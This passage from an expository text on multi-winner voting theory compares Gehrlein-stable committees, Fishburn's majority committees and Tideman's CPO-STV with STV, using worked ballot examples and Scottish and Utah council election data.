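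A council chosen in Gehrlein's way could therefore leave nearly half the voters without a representative. But representation is not the purpose of every election. *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote* (McCune, Martin and colleagues, 2023) considers a two-winner election in which 52 per cent of voters rank the candidates ABCD and 48 per cent rank them CDAB. If they were electing a council, choosing A and C would give each group its favourite. If they were sports coaches awarding prizes to two athletes, there would be a good case for A and B, since most coaches prefer B to C.

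Aziz and colleagues recommend Gehrlein's committees for shortlists, such as a list of applicants for an academic post. The argument is strongest if somebody will later pick one name from the list, because no majority of the voters would have preferred a candidate left off the list to the person picked. Barberà and Coelho (2007), in *How to Choose a Non-Controversial List with k Names*, examined six procedures that institutions use to draw up such lists. All six can fail to produce a weakly stable list when one exists, even if people vote sincerely.

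The defence is weaker when voters disagree about what they are looking for. In the election with 1,000 voters, the two groups rank the candidates in exactly opposite orders, so the head-to-head results show only which group is larger, not which candidates both groups would consider good. A shortlist of ten would then contain only one group's candidates. That may be acceptable if a majority vote will settle the final choice anyway, but not if the list is meant to offer a real choice.

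### Adding a seat

A usable rule also has to elect somebody when there is no stable committee. Ratliff adapted two single-seat Condorcet methods to elect committees, and Kamwa calls the resulting rules Kemeny–Ratliff and Dodgson–Ratliff. The first elects the committee whose members lose to non-members by the smallest total margin. The second elects the committee that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become stable. Both elect a stable committee if there is one.

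Ratliff's own example has 33 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | A D B C |
| 10 | C D B A |
| 6 | A B C D |
| 5 | B C D A |
| 1 | B A C D |
| 1 | D C A B |

A beats each of the others by 17 to 16. The other three form a cycle, in which B beats C and C beats D, both by 22 to 11, and D beats B by 21 to 12. Stable committees therefore exist only for one seat and for four. For two seats, the only loss by a member of {A, B} to a nonmember is B's loss to D, by nine votes. For every other pair, the losing margins add up to at least 11, so the Kemeny–Ratliff rule elects {A, B}.

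For three seats, every committee that includes A splits the cycle and loses a contest by nine or 11 votes. {B, C, D} loses all three of its contests with A, but by one vote each, so its losses total three votes and it wins. The Dodgson–Ratliff rule elects the same committees. A, the Condorcet winner, gets a seat when there are one or two seats but not when there are three.

Coelho proposed counting the contests that members lose and ignoring the margins. On these ballots, {B, C, D} loses three contests while each trio that includes A loses only one, so A keeps a seat. Kamwa proves that this rule always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, although here it leaves a three-way tie. Kamwa also compared six rules of this kind, including Ratliff's two, and found that none is monotonic, so switching to one of them would not fix STV's best-known fault.

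A's loss violates enlargement consistency, the requirement that everyone who wins with k seats also wins with k + 1. This seems essential for a shortlist, since it would be odd to drop the best applicant because the list got one place longer. Barberà and Coelho proved that no rule can satisfy enlargement consistency and also always elect a weakly stable committee when one exists.

The proof in Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) needs only one election in which the stable committees for two and three seats have no members in common. Six ballots are enough: ABCDE, ABDEC, ABECD, CDEAB, DECAB and ECDAB. A beats B by six to nil. C beats D, D beats E and E beats C, each by four to two. Every other contest is tied at three votes each.

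| Seats | Only weakly stable committee |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | {A} |
| 2 | {A, B} |
| 3 | {C, D, E} |

Any rule that always elects a weakly stable committee has to replace both winners when a third seat is added. The ties make this possible, because A and B can win with or without the cycle.

Strong stability avoids the problem because strongly stable committees consist of whole layers from the top, so a larger one contains every smaller one. In this election, the ties put all five candidates in one layer, so no committee with fewer than five seats is strongly stable and the rule may elect any candidates. Aziz and colleagues give a rule that satisfies both requirements. It ranks the candidates by how many contests they win, breaks ties in a fixed order, and elects the top k.

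This rule is enlargement consistent by construction. It also elects every strongly stable committee, because each member beats all m − k outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the m − k − 1 other outsiders, so the members fill the first k places. However, the rule can pass over a weakly stable committee. On the six ballots, A, C, D and E each win one contest and B wins none. With alphabetical tie-breaking, the rule fills two seats with A and C, although E beats C. The committee {A, B} is weakly stable, since nobody beats A and only A beats B.

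Enlargement consistency matters less for a council, and Woodall rejected it for proportional elections. STV violates it too. With the original ballots in McCune and Graham-Squire's invented election, STV elects B if there is one seat, but A and D if there are two.

Ties also make stable committees harder to find. For the strong version, a computer finds the layers and adds up their sizes from the top until it reaches or passes k, which takes polynomial time in the size of the election. For the weak version, the candidates form blocks that may tie with each other, and a committee can include a block only if it also includes every block that beats it. On the six ballots, the blocks are {A}, {B} and {C, D, E}. A committee of four must consist of {A} and {C, D, E}, because {B} cannot enter without {A}.

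With many blocks, we have to find a combination with exactly the right number of members. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a container must be filled exactly with items of fixed sizes. Aziz and colleagues use that problem to prove that deciding whether a weakly stable committee exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. Checking a proposed committee is still easy, since it only requires looking up k(m − k) results. The difficulty hardly matters in a public election, where exact ties are rare, but a small panel voting on a long list of applicants can easily produce many ties.

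### Scottish council elections

McCune and colleagues looked for these committees in the ballots of 1,070 multi-seat Scottish council elections, nearly all for three or four seats. They compared STV with sequential ranked-choice voting, which several cities in Utah have used for council elections since 2019. This method fills the first seat by the alternative vote, deletes the winner from every ballot, and repeats the process for the next seat. Unlike STV, it uses up no votes when a candidate is elected, so the same voters can decide every seat.

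| Result | Elections |
| --- | --- |
| A strongly stable committee of the right size exists | 1,052 of 1,070 |
| Sequential ranked-choice voting elects it | 1,024 of 1,052 (97.3 per cent) |
| STV elects it | about 590 of 1,052 (56.1 per cent) |
| The two methods elect different winners | 485 of 1,070 (45.3 per cent) |

Cycles and ties prevented a stable committee in only 18 of the Scottish elections with more than one seat. (McCune and Graham-Squire count 1,049 such elections in their companion study of monotonicity, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.) In simulations with random ballots, six candidates and three seats, McCune and colleagues found a stable committee only about 42 per cent of the time.

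The high rate for sequential ranked-choice voting is not guaranteed, because the alternative vote can eliminate a Condorcet winner early. This seldom happened in Scotland, so repeating the alternative vote usually elected candidates in the order of their head-to-head ranking.

The methods' winners differed by one person in 474 of the 485 elections and by two in the other 11. In 293 elections, STV elected candidates from more parties, and in none did it elect candidates from fewer. When McCune and colleagues reran all the elections as if there were only two seats, the methods disagreed in 593, and STV elected the stable committee in 437 of the 1,045 elections that had one. (Voters might have filled in their ballots differently for two seats.)

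The St Andrews ward in Fife, which elected four councillors in 2012, shows how much a stable committee can differ from the STV result. STV elected one candidate each from the Scottish National Party, the Liberal Democrats, the Conservatives and Labour. The stable committee, which sequential ranked-choice voting would have elected, was three Liberal Democrats and the Conservative. It would have given the Liberal Democrats three-quarters of the seats with 29 per cent of the first preferences (1,290 of 4,411).

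The Liberal Democrats' candidates seem to have been acceptable to voters on both sides. Once Melville, the first Liberal Democrat, had won a seat and been removed from the ballots, Sangster's first preferences rose from 298 to 608, and Sangster beat the Conservative in the last round by 2,120 to 1,271. Under STV, Sangster was the second candidate eliminated. McCune and colleagues also found that 8.2 per cent of voters had none of their top four choices elected under STV, compared with 24.8 per cent under the stable committee.

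STV fails to elect Gehrlein's committee in more than two-fifths of the elections where one exists. Anyone who wants proportional representation should expect many such departures, and the St Andrews example suggests why. But Droop proportionality probably does not require all of them, because it requires so little in most Scottish wards. Some may result from the details of the count.

The 2021 council election in Genola, Utah, had 378 voters and two seats. Robison had 197 first preferences, Hughes 93 and Lundberg 88. Among Robison's voters, 96 ranked Lundberg second, 86 ranked Hughes second and 15 listed nobody else. Lundberg therefore beats Hughes head to head by 184 votes (88 + 96) to 179 (93 + 86). Robison beats them both, so the stable committee is Robison and Lundberg, who won the actual election under sequential ranked-choice voting.

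Under STV, the quota is 126 and Robison has a surplus of 71, so each of Robison's ballots transfers at 36 per cent of its value. Lundberg gains 34.6 votes and Hughes 31.0. Hughes then leads by 124.0 to 122.6, so Lundberg is eliminated and Hughes takes the seat. Among Robison's voters, Lundberg leads Hughes by ten. The head-to-head contest counts that lead in full, which is enough to overcome Hughes's lead of five in first preferences. STV reduces it to 3.6 because most of the value of those votes has already gone to electing Robison. Droop proportionality requires only that Robison win a seat, so it permits either result.

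## Majority votes between whole committees

Gehrlein's condition compares one member with one outsider at a time. In 1981 Fishburn proposed voting on whole committees instead. He defined a majority committee as one that wins a majority vote against each other committee of the same size. With one seat, this is the Condorcet winner. With more seats, voters judge the members together, so a voter might think highly of two candidates but not want both on the same committee.

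This definition needs voters' preferences over committees, but ordinary ballots rank candidates, as Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) point out in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*. To use it, we have to work out which of two pairs of candidates a voter with the ballot ABCD would prefer.

### From ranked candidates to ranked committees

Suppose there are two seats. Most pairs of committees are easy for this voter to compare. For example, {A, B} has B where {A, C} has C, so the voter presumably prefers {A, B}. The hard comparison is between {A, D}, the voter's first and last choices, and {B, C}, the two in the middle.

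One method compares committees only by the member the voter ranks highest, on the theory that this person will represent the voter. It picks {A, D} because the voter prefers A to B. It also treats the voter as indifferent between {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, since A is on all three.

A lexicographic comparison starts with the best member of each committee and moves on to the second best only if the best members are the same person. This also favors {A, D}. But the comparison can equally well start with the worst members, which favors {B, C} because C is better than D.

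In *How hard is it to tell which is a Condorcet committee?*, Darmann (2013) gives candidates points for their positions on the ballot and adds up the points of each committee. The best-known scale is Borda's, which gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked lower. On a ballot that ranks A, B, C and D in that order, they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so {A, D} and {B, C} tie with three each. A scale that gives one point to the first choice alone favours {A, D}, while one that gives a point to each of the top three favours {B, C}.

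Kaymak and Sanver (2003), in *Sets of alternatives as Condorcet winners*, use a more cautious test. One committee dominates another for a voter if its best member is at least as good as the other's best, its second-best member is at least as good as the other's second best, and so on. If a voter ranks four candidates in the order A, B, C, D, neither {A, D} nor {B, C} dominates the other, because A is better than B but D is worse than C.

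| Method | Choice of the voter ABCD |
| --- | --- |
| Best member only | {A, D} |
| Lexicographic, from the top | {A, D} |
| Lexicographic, from the bottom | {B, C} |
| Borda scores | Tie |
| Dominance | No verdict |

With four candidates and two seats, this is the only one of the 15 pairs of committees that dominance leaves unranked. The number of pairs a ballot leaves unranked grows with the size of the election, to 35 of 190 with six candidates and three seats and 8,295 of 21,945 (38 per cent) with ten candidates and four seats.

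### Verdicts that depend on the method

Kamwa and Merlin (2018), in *Coincidence of Condorcet Committees*, give an example with three voters, whose ballots are ABCD, DABC and CABD. Here is how they would vote between {A, B} and {C, D}:

| Method | ABCD | DABC | CABD | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best member only | {A, B} | {C, D} | {C, D} | {C, D} by 2 to 1 |
| Lexicographic, from the top | {A, B} | {C, D} | {C, D} | {C, D} by 2 to 1 |
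| Lexicographic, from the bottom | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B} by 3 to 0 |
| Borda scores | {A, B} | Tie | Tie | {A, B} by 1 to 0 |
| Dominance | {A, B} | No verdict | No verdict | {A, B} by 1 to 0 |

The last two voters face the same dilemma as the voter above, since {C, D} contains both their favourite and their last choice. Their ballots don't show whether they would accept their last choice to get their favourite. The choice of method therefore determines how their votes count, and in this election that decides the result.

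Some voters fit none of these methods. Kamwa and Merlin imagine a member of a hiring panel who has to fill two academic posts and ranks four applicants ABCD for research and DCBA for teaching. This person might want A and D, one excellent researcher and one excellent teacher. Kamwa and Merlin therefore consider voters who like diversity and whose favourite pair is their first and last choices. Suppose five such voters cast the ballots ABDC, BDCA, CBDA, CDBA and DABC. B and D each beat A and C head to head, so {B, D} is the Gehrlein committee. But A and C are the first and last choices, in either order, on three of the five ballots, so {A, C} is the majority committee.

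Aziz and colleagues think Fishburn's idea suits groups whose members must work closely together, such as small working parties. They leave it aside because a ranking of individuals is a poor guide to what voters think of such a group.

### Cycles between committees

Even if every voter compares committees by the same method, there may be no majority committee. The simplest reason is a cycle among the candidates. Kaymak and Sanver use the three ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, on which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. With two seats, {A, B} beats {A, C} because B beats C, {A, C} beats {B, C} because A beats B, and {B, C} beats {A, B} because C beats A. The committees in each pair differ by one member, so all methods that take every member into account give the same cycle.

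A cycle between committees can also appear where the candidates have none. On the ballots ABCD, DABC and CABD, the head-to-head results give a perfect ranking, in which A beats everyone, B beats C and D, and C beats D. But if voters compare committees lexicographically from the top, all six committees form one long cycle, each beating the next by two votes to one:

{A, B} → {A, C} → {A, D} → {B, C} → {B, D} → {C, D} → {A, B}

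If the same voters compare from the bottom, {A, B} beats all five other committees.

Majority committees are in fact harder to find than Gehrlein's. Suppose an outsider X beats or ties with a committee member Y. Put X in Y's place and change nothing else. Everyone who prefers X to Y prefers the new committee, so the old one fails to beat it. Hence every majority committee is strongly Gehrlein-stable, provided that voters always welcome the replacement of a member by someone they like better. Kamwa and Merlin prove this for lexicographic comparisons and extend it to all preferences that satisfy this proviso. (Voters who look only at the best member, or who want diversity, do not satisfy it.)

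The converse fails in Kamwa and Merlin's election with seven voters, whose ballots are ABCD, ABDC, BACD, CADB, CBDA, DACB and DBCA. A and B each beat C and D by four votes to three, so {A, B} is the Gehrlein committee. But each of the last four voters ranks C and D first and third, in some order, and A and B second and fourth. For these voters {C, D} dominates {A, B}, so four of the seven would vote to replace the whole committee. {C, D} is not a majority committee either, since A beats D and so {A, C} beats {C, D}.

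This result is also awkward for Gehrlein's committees. No single outsider beats any member in a majority vote, yet a majority prefers the two outsiders together to the committee. This happens because a different majority supports the member in each one-to-one contest.

### Which committees can win

Kaymak and Sanver assume only that voters think a committee improves when one of its members is replaced by someone they like better. They consider all the committee preferences that fit a ballot under this assumption, rather than choosing one method of deriving them. They prove two results about when a committee is undefeated in majority votes against all others of its size.

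A committee is undefeated whatever the voters' exact preferences if and only if it dominates each rival for at least half the voters. Few elections have such a committee. A committee is undefeated for some possible set of preferences if and only if no rival dominates it for a majority of voters.

On the three ballots ABCD, DABC and CABD, {A, B} meets only the weaker condition, which is consistent with its winning under one lexicographic method and losing under the other. In the election with seven voters, {A, B} fails the weaker condition too, because {C, D} dominates it for a majority of voters.

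Kamwa and Merlin object that the weaker condition is too easy to meet, because it lets each voter have whatever preferences most favor the committee in question. If all voters must use the same lexicographic method in every election, a committee that no rival dominates can still lose. The condition is more useful for ruling committees out than for choosing a winner.

### A clean sweep for 51 per cent

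Suppose 100 voters are filling three seats from six candidates, and 51 vote ABCDEF while 49 vote DEFABC. There are 20 possible committees. A, B and C are the top three choices of the 51 voters, so {A, B, C} beats each of the other 19 committees if voters take every member into account. This holds whether voters compare the best members first, compare the worst members first, or use Borda scores.

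Droop proportionality requires {A, B, D} instead. The quota is 25, so the 51 voters have more than two quotas and must get A and B, while the 49 have more than one and must get D. Yet {A, B, C} beats {A, B, D} by 51 to 49, because each of the 51 voters casts a full vote for C over D even though both committees include their two favourites. CPO-STV, a version of STV that Tideman devised, avoids this by transferring votes when it scores two committees.

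The same thing happens whenever a majority ranks the same k candidates at the top, in any order. *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule* (2016) observes that if voters extend their rankings to committees in some natural way, each voter's favourite committee consists of their top k candidates. The majority therefore shares a favourite committee, which wins every vote against another committee. The fixed-majority criterion requires a rule to elect this committee. That may be reasonable for an executive that has to act as a team, but it rules out proportional representation.

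Voters who judge a committee only by their favourite member of it are an exception. The 51 voters are indifferent between {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, because A is on both, so {A, B, D} wins by 49 votes to 0. Comparing committees this way also works well on the 49–49–2 ballots, where the Condorcet winner C kept B out of Gehrlein's committee. {A, B} beats both {A, C} and {B, C} by 49 votes to 2, so the two large groups each get a seat.

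But the method errs in the opposite direction, because it ignores voters' preferences for a second representative. Suppose there are two seats, 90 voters rank the candidates ABD and ten rank them DBA. {A, D} beats {A, B} by 10 votes to 0, since the 90 voters have A either way, and it beats {B, D} by 90 to 0. So one-tenth of the voters get half the seats, although the other 90 make up more than two Droop quotas and should elect both A and B.

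### The work of checking a winner

Gehrlein stability is easy to check, but testing whether a committee is a majority committee may require comparing it with every other committee. With m candidates and k seats, there are m!/(k!(m − k)!) possible committees, which is 210 for ten candidates and four seats and 184,756 for 20 candidates and ten seats.

Darmann studies whether there is a quicker way when voters compare committees by adding up scores. There is one if each voter gives one point to a single favourite. A voter then cares only whether that favourite is elected, so the k candidates with the most first preferences never lose a vote to another committee. It is just as easy if each voter names one candidate to oppose.

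Checking whether a given committee is undefeated becomes hard as soon as voters give a point to each of two candidates. Darmann proves that the problem is then coNP-complete, and that it is also coNP-complete with Borda scores. If a particular committee beats the given one, that can be verified quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for showing that no such committee exists.

The proof for two points turns the search for a challenger into a covering problem. Suppose many voters each support two candidates, none of whom is on the present committee. A challenger, which has only k places, wins over all these voters only if it includes at least one candidate from every pair. Finding a small set that does this for a long list of pairs is a classic hard problem.

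Deciding whether an undefeated committee exists at all is at least as hard, and Darmann proves that it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. These results concern the worst case as elections grow. In a four-seat election with ten candidates, a computer can easily compare one committee with the 209 others, so the difficulty matters mainly when there are many candidates and seats.

### Letting voters rank committees

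If voters ranked the committees themselves, there would be no need to derive their preferences. Grossi notes that any single-winner rule could then treat each committee as one alternative, but that every ballot would have to rank all the possible committees. With ten candidates and four seats, there are 210. Many voters rank only a few names even on an ordinary ballot, so they would leave most of the committees unranked.

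Direct ballots would carry more information, though. Four candidates can form six pairs, which a voter can rank in 720 ways. Only 48 of these orders fit a ranking of the candidates in which replacing a member with a higher-ranked one always improves the committee. These are the two lexicographic orders for each of the 24 possible rankings. Kamwa and Merlin give an example of an order that no ranking of the four candidates can express. The voter prefers {A, C} to {B, C} but {B, D} to {A, D}, so A is a better colleague for C and B a better one for D.

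Naming only a favourite committee would be less work for voters, but with 210 to choose from, the most popular might get very few votes. Complete rankings of committees wouldn't help a minority either. If 51 voters rank {A, B, C} first, it wins every contest, and the other 49 get nobody.

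## CPO-STV: comparing two committees by transferring votes

Tideman's CPO-STV (comparison of pairs of outcomes by the single transferable vote) compares each possible committee with every other, like a majority vote between committees. But each voter has only one vote, and electing a candidate uses up a quota of votes, as in STV. In the preface to *Collective Decisions and Voting* (2006), Tideman recalls spending many dozens of hours in the mid-1980s on how to elect a group before he arrived at this rule, which he published in 1995.

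### How the comparison works

The quota is n/(k+1), for n voters and k seats. To compare two committees:

1. Strike out every candidate who is on neither committee. Each vote goes to the highest remaining name on the ballot.
2. If a candidate who is on both committees has more than the quota, transfer the surplus to the next remaining names on those ballots. Repeat this until no shared member is above the quota, and leave everybody else's votes where they are.
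3. Add up the votes of each committee's members. The higher total wins.

A committee that beats all the others wins the election. If no committee does, the winner is the one whose worst loss is smallest.

Step 1 strikes out candidates because they are irrelevant to the choice between these two committees, not because they have too few votes. They return for the next comparison. Shared members add the same number of votes to both totals, so the result depends on the members who belong to only one committee.

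In the three-seat election with 51 ABCDEF ballots and 49 DEFABC ballots, the quota is 25. When {A, B, C} is compared with {A, B, D}, A has 51 votes and passes 26 to B, who passes one to C. D has 49. {A, B, D}, the committee that Droop proportionality requires, therefore wins by a total of 99 votes to 51, although it lost a plain majority vote by 49 to 51.

### A three-seat election

Here are 100 ballots for three seats, with a quota of 25:

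| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | Andrea |
| 34 | Carter, Brad, Delilah |
| 7 | Brad, Delilah |
| 8 | Delilah, Brad |
| 5 | Delilah, Eric |
| 21 | Eric, Delilah |

Under STV, Andrea and Carter win seats immediately, and Carter's surplus of nine votes goes to Brad. Eric then has 21 votes, Brad 16 and Delilah 13. Delilah is eliminated, eight of her votes go to Brad and five to Eric, and Eric wins the last seat by 26 votes to 24.

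CPO-STV elects Delilah instead of Eric. These are the three comparisons between committees that include Andrea and Carter:

| Committees | Struck out | Votes of the members who differ | Totals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With Delilah v. with Eric | Brad | Delilah 29, Eric 21 | 79 to 71 |
| With Delilah v. with Brad | Eric | Delilah 34, Brad 16 | 84 to 66 |
| With Eric v. with Brad | Delilah | Eric 26, Brad 24 | 76 to 74 |

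In the comparison with Eric's committee, Delilah starts with 13 votes and gains seven from Brad's voters. She also receives Carter's surplus of nine, because Brad, the next name on those ballots, is excluded. The last row shows the contest that remained under STV after Delilah was eliminated. She would have won either of the other two contests, but she had the fewest votes when STV eliminated her. Tideman and Richardson's main argument for CPO-STV, in *Better Voting Methods Through Technology* (2000), is that a candidate can have few votes early in the count and still be the consensus choice of voters whose favourites drop out later.

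Andrea, Carter and Delilah also beat the other seven possible committees. Their closest contest is against Brad, Carter and Eric, which they win 63 to 62. That contest includes all five candidates, so Delilah has only her own 13 first preferences, and the seven Brad voters and 21 Eric voters who rank her second count against her. First preferences matter a great deal again when two committees differ by several members.

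If two of Andrea's voters stay home, the quota falls to 24.5 and Brad, Carter and Eric win that contest by 62 to 60.5. They also beat every other committee, so losing two votes changes two of the three winners. CPO-STV removes luck from the order of elimination, but the result of a close election can still depend on very few votes.

### Why only shared members pass on votes

On a mailing list about election methods, James Green-Armytage explained why the rule holds back the other surpluses. In a comparison of Andrea, Carter and Delilah with Andrea, Brad and Delilah, Carter has 34 votes, nine more than the quota, and all 34 ballots name Brad next. Transferring the surplus would move nine votes to Brad, Carter's opponent in this comparison, even though those voters prefer Carter.

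Carter therefore keeps all 34 of his votes. Delilah is on both committees, so her surplus is transferred. She has 34 votes after receiving Eric's 21, but only eight of her ballots name Brad next, which gives him about two more votes. Carter's committee wins 84 to 59.

The one-seat case shows most clearly why this restriction is needed. If 60 voters prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X, the quota is 50. Transferring X's surplus of ten to Y would leave each with 50 votes, and every contest would end in a tie.

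Transferring no surpluses would also be a mistake. In the two-seat election with 90 ABD ballots and ten DBA ballots, A would keep all 90 votes when {A, B} is compared with {A, D}. D would then beat B by ten votes to none, just as when voters judge a committee only by their favourite member. If A's surplus is transferred, A keeps 33⅓ votes and B gets the other 56⅔, so {A, B} wins by 90 to 43⅓.

When ballots run out of names, some votes cannot be transferred. *Source code for pref_voting.proportional_methods* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2026) follows Meek's approach and lowers the quota within each comparison as votes drop out of that comparison.

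### One seat, or one loser

With one seat, CPO-STV becomes a Condorcet method. Each committee is a single candidate, so the two committees being compared have no members in common, and no votes move. Each ballot counts for whichever candidate it ranks higher. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins. Otherwise, CPO-STV uses min-max, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest.

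When k+1 candidates stand for k seats, CPO-STV gives the same result as ordinary STV. The 49–49–2 election (ballots ACB, BCA and CAB) shows why. Under STV, A and B each transfer a surplus of 15⅔ votes to C, who ends with 2 + 31⅓ = 33⅓, so all three candidates have exactly a quota. C loses because it is the only candidate that never had a surplus.

In the comparison of {A, B} with {A, C}, only A's surplus is transferred, so C reaches 17⅔ votes while B keeps 49. Tideman argues that the STV committee wins in every such election. When ballots are complete, the loser reaches a full quota only if all the winners' surpluses are transferred. Any rival committee replaces one STV winner with the loser. The comparison does not transfer that winner's surplus, so the winner stays above the quota and the loser stays below it.

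The argument also applies to larger elections, because two committees that differ by one member have k+1 candidates between them, and step 1 eliminates everyone else. So if a committee beats every other committee, its members would also win an STV count against any one candidate outside it.

So C, the Condorcet winner, gets no seat, as Droop proportionality requires. D also gets no seat in Woodall's two-seat election, where A, B and C have 36, 34 and 30 per cent of the first preferences and D is everyone's second choice. When {A, D} is compared with {A, B}, D receives 30 per cent of the vote from C's voters and 2⅔ per cent from A's surplus, a total of 32⅔ per cent, which is less than B's 34.

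But a compromise candidate can win a seat under CPO-STV when few of the rivals have a quota. Suppose there are two seats again, and four groups of 28, 25, 24 and 23 voters rank A, B, C and D first, respectively. Everyone ranks E second, and nobody ranks a third candidate. STV eliminates E first, because E has no first preferences, and elects A and B. Under CPO-STV, {A, E} beats {A, B}, because E receives 47 votes from the supporters of C and D, while B has 25. {A, E} also beats every other committee, the closest being {B, C}, by 51 to 49. E is the Condorcet winner, and since no favourite has a quota of 33⅓, no solid coalition is entitled to a seat that would keep E out.

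### When no committee beats all the others

Min-max has a serious weakness, which CPO-STV takes over. Here are 100 ballots for one seat:

| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 17 | A B C D |
| 17 | B C A D |
| 17 | C A B D |
| 16 | D A B C |
| 16 | D B C A |
| 17 | D C A B |

A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 66 to 34, and C beats A by 67 to 33. D loses to each of them by 51 to 49. The Smith set is {A, B, C}, but min-max elects D because D's worst loss is by two votes, while A, B and C each lose once by at least 32.

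D's win violates both the majority guarantee and the Smith criterion. A solid coalition of 51 voters ranks A, B and C above D, and with one seat the quota is 50, so Droop proportionality requires one of those three to win. CPO-STV as Tideman defined it can therefore fail Droop proportionality, the one criterion that everyone expects of STV. The failure requires a cycle with wide margins and an outsider who loses narrowly to everyone in it, which is probably rare in a large electorate.

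Choosing only from the Smith set fixes this. Green-Armytage, in *A Survey of Basic Voting Methods*, places "Smith + minimax" directly after plain min-max in a progression of Condorcet methods. On these ballots it elects C, whose loss by 32 votes is slightly smaller than A's or B's. In *Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods*, Green-Armytage names several other rules that always choose from the Smith set, including ranked pairs (also invented by Tideman), Schulze's beatpath method and Kemeny's method. CPO-STV can use any of them, since they need only the margins between committees. Holliday and Pacuit's program uses min-max by default, but the user can replace it.

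It is less clear what this achieves with several seats. Electowiki's *CPO-STV* notes that nobody has proved that the rule satisfies Droop proportionality, and suggests that it could only if the cycle-resolving method chooses from the Smith set of committees. Tideman's argument about k+1 candidates gives a partial answer. Suppose a committee W gives a solid coalition fewer seats than Droop proportionality guarantees. Add one of the coalition's unelected candidates to W and hold an STV count among these k+1 candidates. The coalition has enough votes to elect all its candidates in this field, so the one candidate who loses is from outside it. STV therefore elects a committee other than W, and that committee beats W.

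So a committee that beats every other always satisfies Droop proportionality, and a violation is possible only when there is a cycle. In that case W still loses to some committee, but the argument doesn't show that it loses to every committee in the Smith set, so W might be in the Smith set itself. Electowiki mentions the crude solution of discarding all committees that violate Droop proportionality before making any comparisons, which always leaves at least one committee.

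Hill and Gazeley argue in *Sequential STV* that when there is a cycle, a majority would have preferred some other result whoever wins, so the most one can hope for is a result that is not too bad. That is reasonable for the choice among A, B and C above, but it does not justify electing D.

### Moving winners up and adding later choices

Tideman left open whether raising a winner on a ballot can ever make that winner lose the seat. With one seat it cannot, because raising X improves X's results and changes no contest between other candidates. X's worst loss therefore gets no bigger, and no other candidate's worst loss gets smaller.

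Some of this carries over to several seats. Suppose a committee containing X beats all the others, and a voter then moves X up. Contests between two committees without X do not change, because step 1 strikes X out. In a contest between the winning committee and one without X, X gains the ballot's full value, and the other members of X's committee together cannot lose more than that. The old winning committee therefore still beats every committee without X, so no committee without X can beat all the others. But the change can affect contests between two committees that both contain X, since X may now use up a vote that used to help one of them. This might create a cycle, and any counterexample to monotonicity would have to involve a cycle before or after the change.

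CPO-STV gives up STV's guarantee that a later preference never harms an earlier one. This is unavoidable, because CPO-STV is a Condorcet method when there is only one seat. In the election with Andrea and Carter, suppose that Eric's 21 voters name nobody after him. Delilah no longer gets their votes when Eric is struck out, so she loses to Brad by 13 to 16, and no committee beats all the others. The committee of Brad, Carter and Eric has the smallest worst loss, a single vote, so min-max elects it. Eric therefore wins a seat that he would lose if his voters named Delilah as their second choice.

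They could hardly have planned this without knowing almost exactly how everyone else would vote. Still, some voters who hear that a second choice can hurt their first will not mark one, and CPO-STV depends on lower preferences more than STV does.

### The amount of counting

With 15 candidates for seven seats, there are 6,435 possible committees and about 20.7 million pairs. With 20 candidates for ten seats, there are 184,756 committees and about 17 billion pairs. Each comparison is a small count with its own transfers.

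In practice, few elections need all the comparisons. If one committee beats all the others, showing this takes only 6,434 comparisons in the 15-candidate case. Holliday and Pacuit's program finds it by going through the list once, keeping a current leader and replacing it with any committee that beats it. A committee that beats all the others takes the lead when its turn comes and never loses it. In a second pass, the program compares the final leader with every other committee. The two passes need fewer than 13,000 comparisons, and the program compares every pair only if this check fails.

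Electowiki suggests starting with the STV winners, who it estimates are almost always the CPO-STV winners too. Discarding committees that violate Droop proportionality also saves a lot of work. With five seats and 60 candidates, there are about 5.5 million committees, but at most 5⁴ × 60 = 37,500 remain if there are four solid coalitions, each with five candidates and entitled to one seat. Schulze later reduced the work by comparing only committees that differ by one member and measuring the strength of each win differently.

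### Real elections and the problem of explaining the rule

Tideman and Richardson used ballots from actual elections to study how often and in what way the choice of STV method changes the winners. Tideman had already reported from such experiments that the sophisticated methods seldom disagree much with the simple ones. When they do disagree, the simple method would generally have given the sophisticated method's result if very few votes had been different. He still thought the sophisticated result was generally easier to defend.

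Hill and Gazeley's Sequential STV, a related method, starts with the STV winners and tests them against one outsider at a time, in contests with k+1 candidates. In the Electoral Reform Society's *Voting matters* (2002), they report trying it on 43 real elections. In 38 of them, the STV winners kept their seats against every challenger. One winner changed in three elections, and the other two produced loops. CPO-STV and STV agree when there are only k+1 candidates, so these tests suggest that CPO-STV would also seldom change the result. They do not cover committees that differ from STV's by two or more members. Hill and Gazeley make the same distinction, describing CPO-STV as a search for the best outcome overall, not merely for one that no single change would improve.

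If the winners rarely change, the extra complexity may not be worth it. Tideman reports that some members of the Electoral Reform Society with long experience of explaining STV thought the public would accept nothing more complicated than the rules Northern Ireland adopted in the early 1970s. Other members would have gone as far as Meek's method but no further. CPO-STV is much harder to follow than either. An STV count fits on one sheet, and a losing candidate can see the stage at which the votes ran out. A CPO-STV result may depend on thousands of separate tallies, which nobody could check by hand.

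The complaint is weaker when one committee beats all the others, because a single tally is enough to answer any one objection. Eric's supporters would only need to see that Delilah has 29 votes to his 21 once Brad is removed. After a cycle there is no such answer, because the winning committee has itself lost to another. Tideman advised using the most sophisticated method whose complexity arouses no significant opposition, and not worrying much about the difference.

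## Hill's election, in which two different pairs each beat every challenger

A committee that beats every other committee under CPO-STV also passes a much smaller test. Each candidate outside the committee enters one (k+1)-way contest, in which that outsider and the committee's k members compete for the same k seats and exactly one candidate loses. The committee passes if the outsider loses every contest. With m candidates the test takes only m − k contests, and with one seat it is the ordinary Condorcet test.

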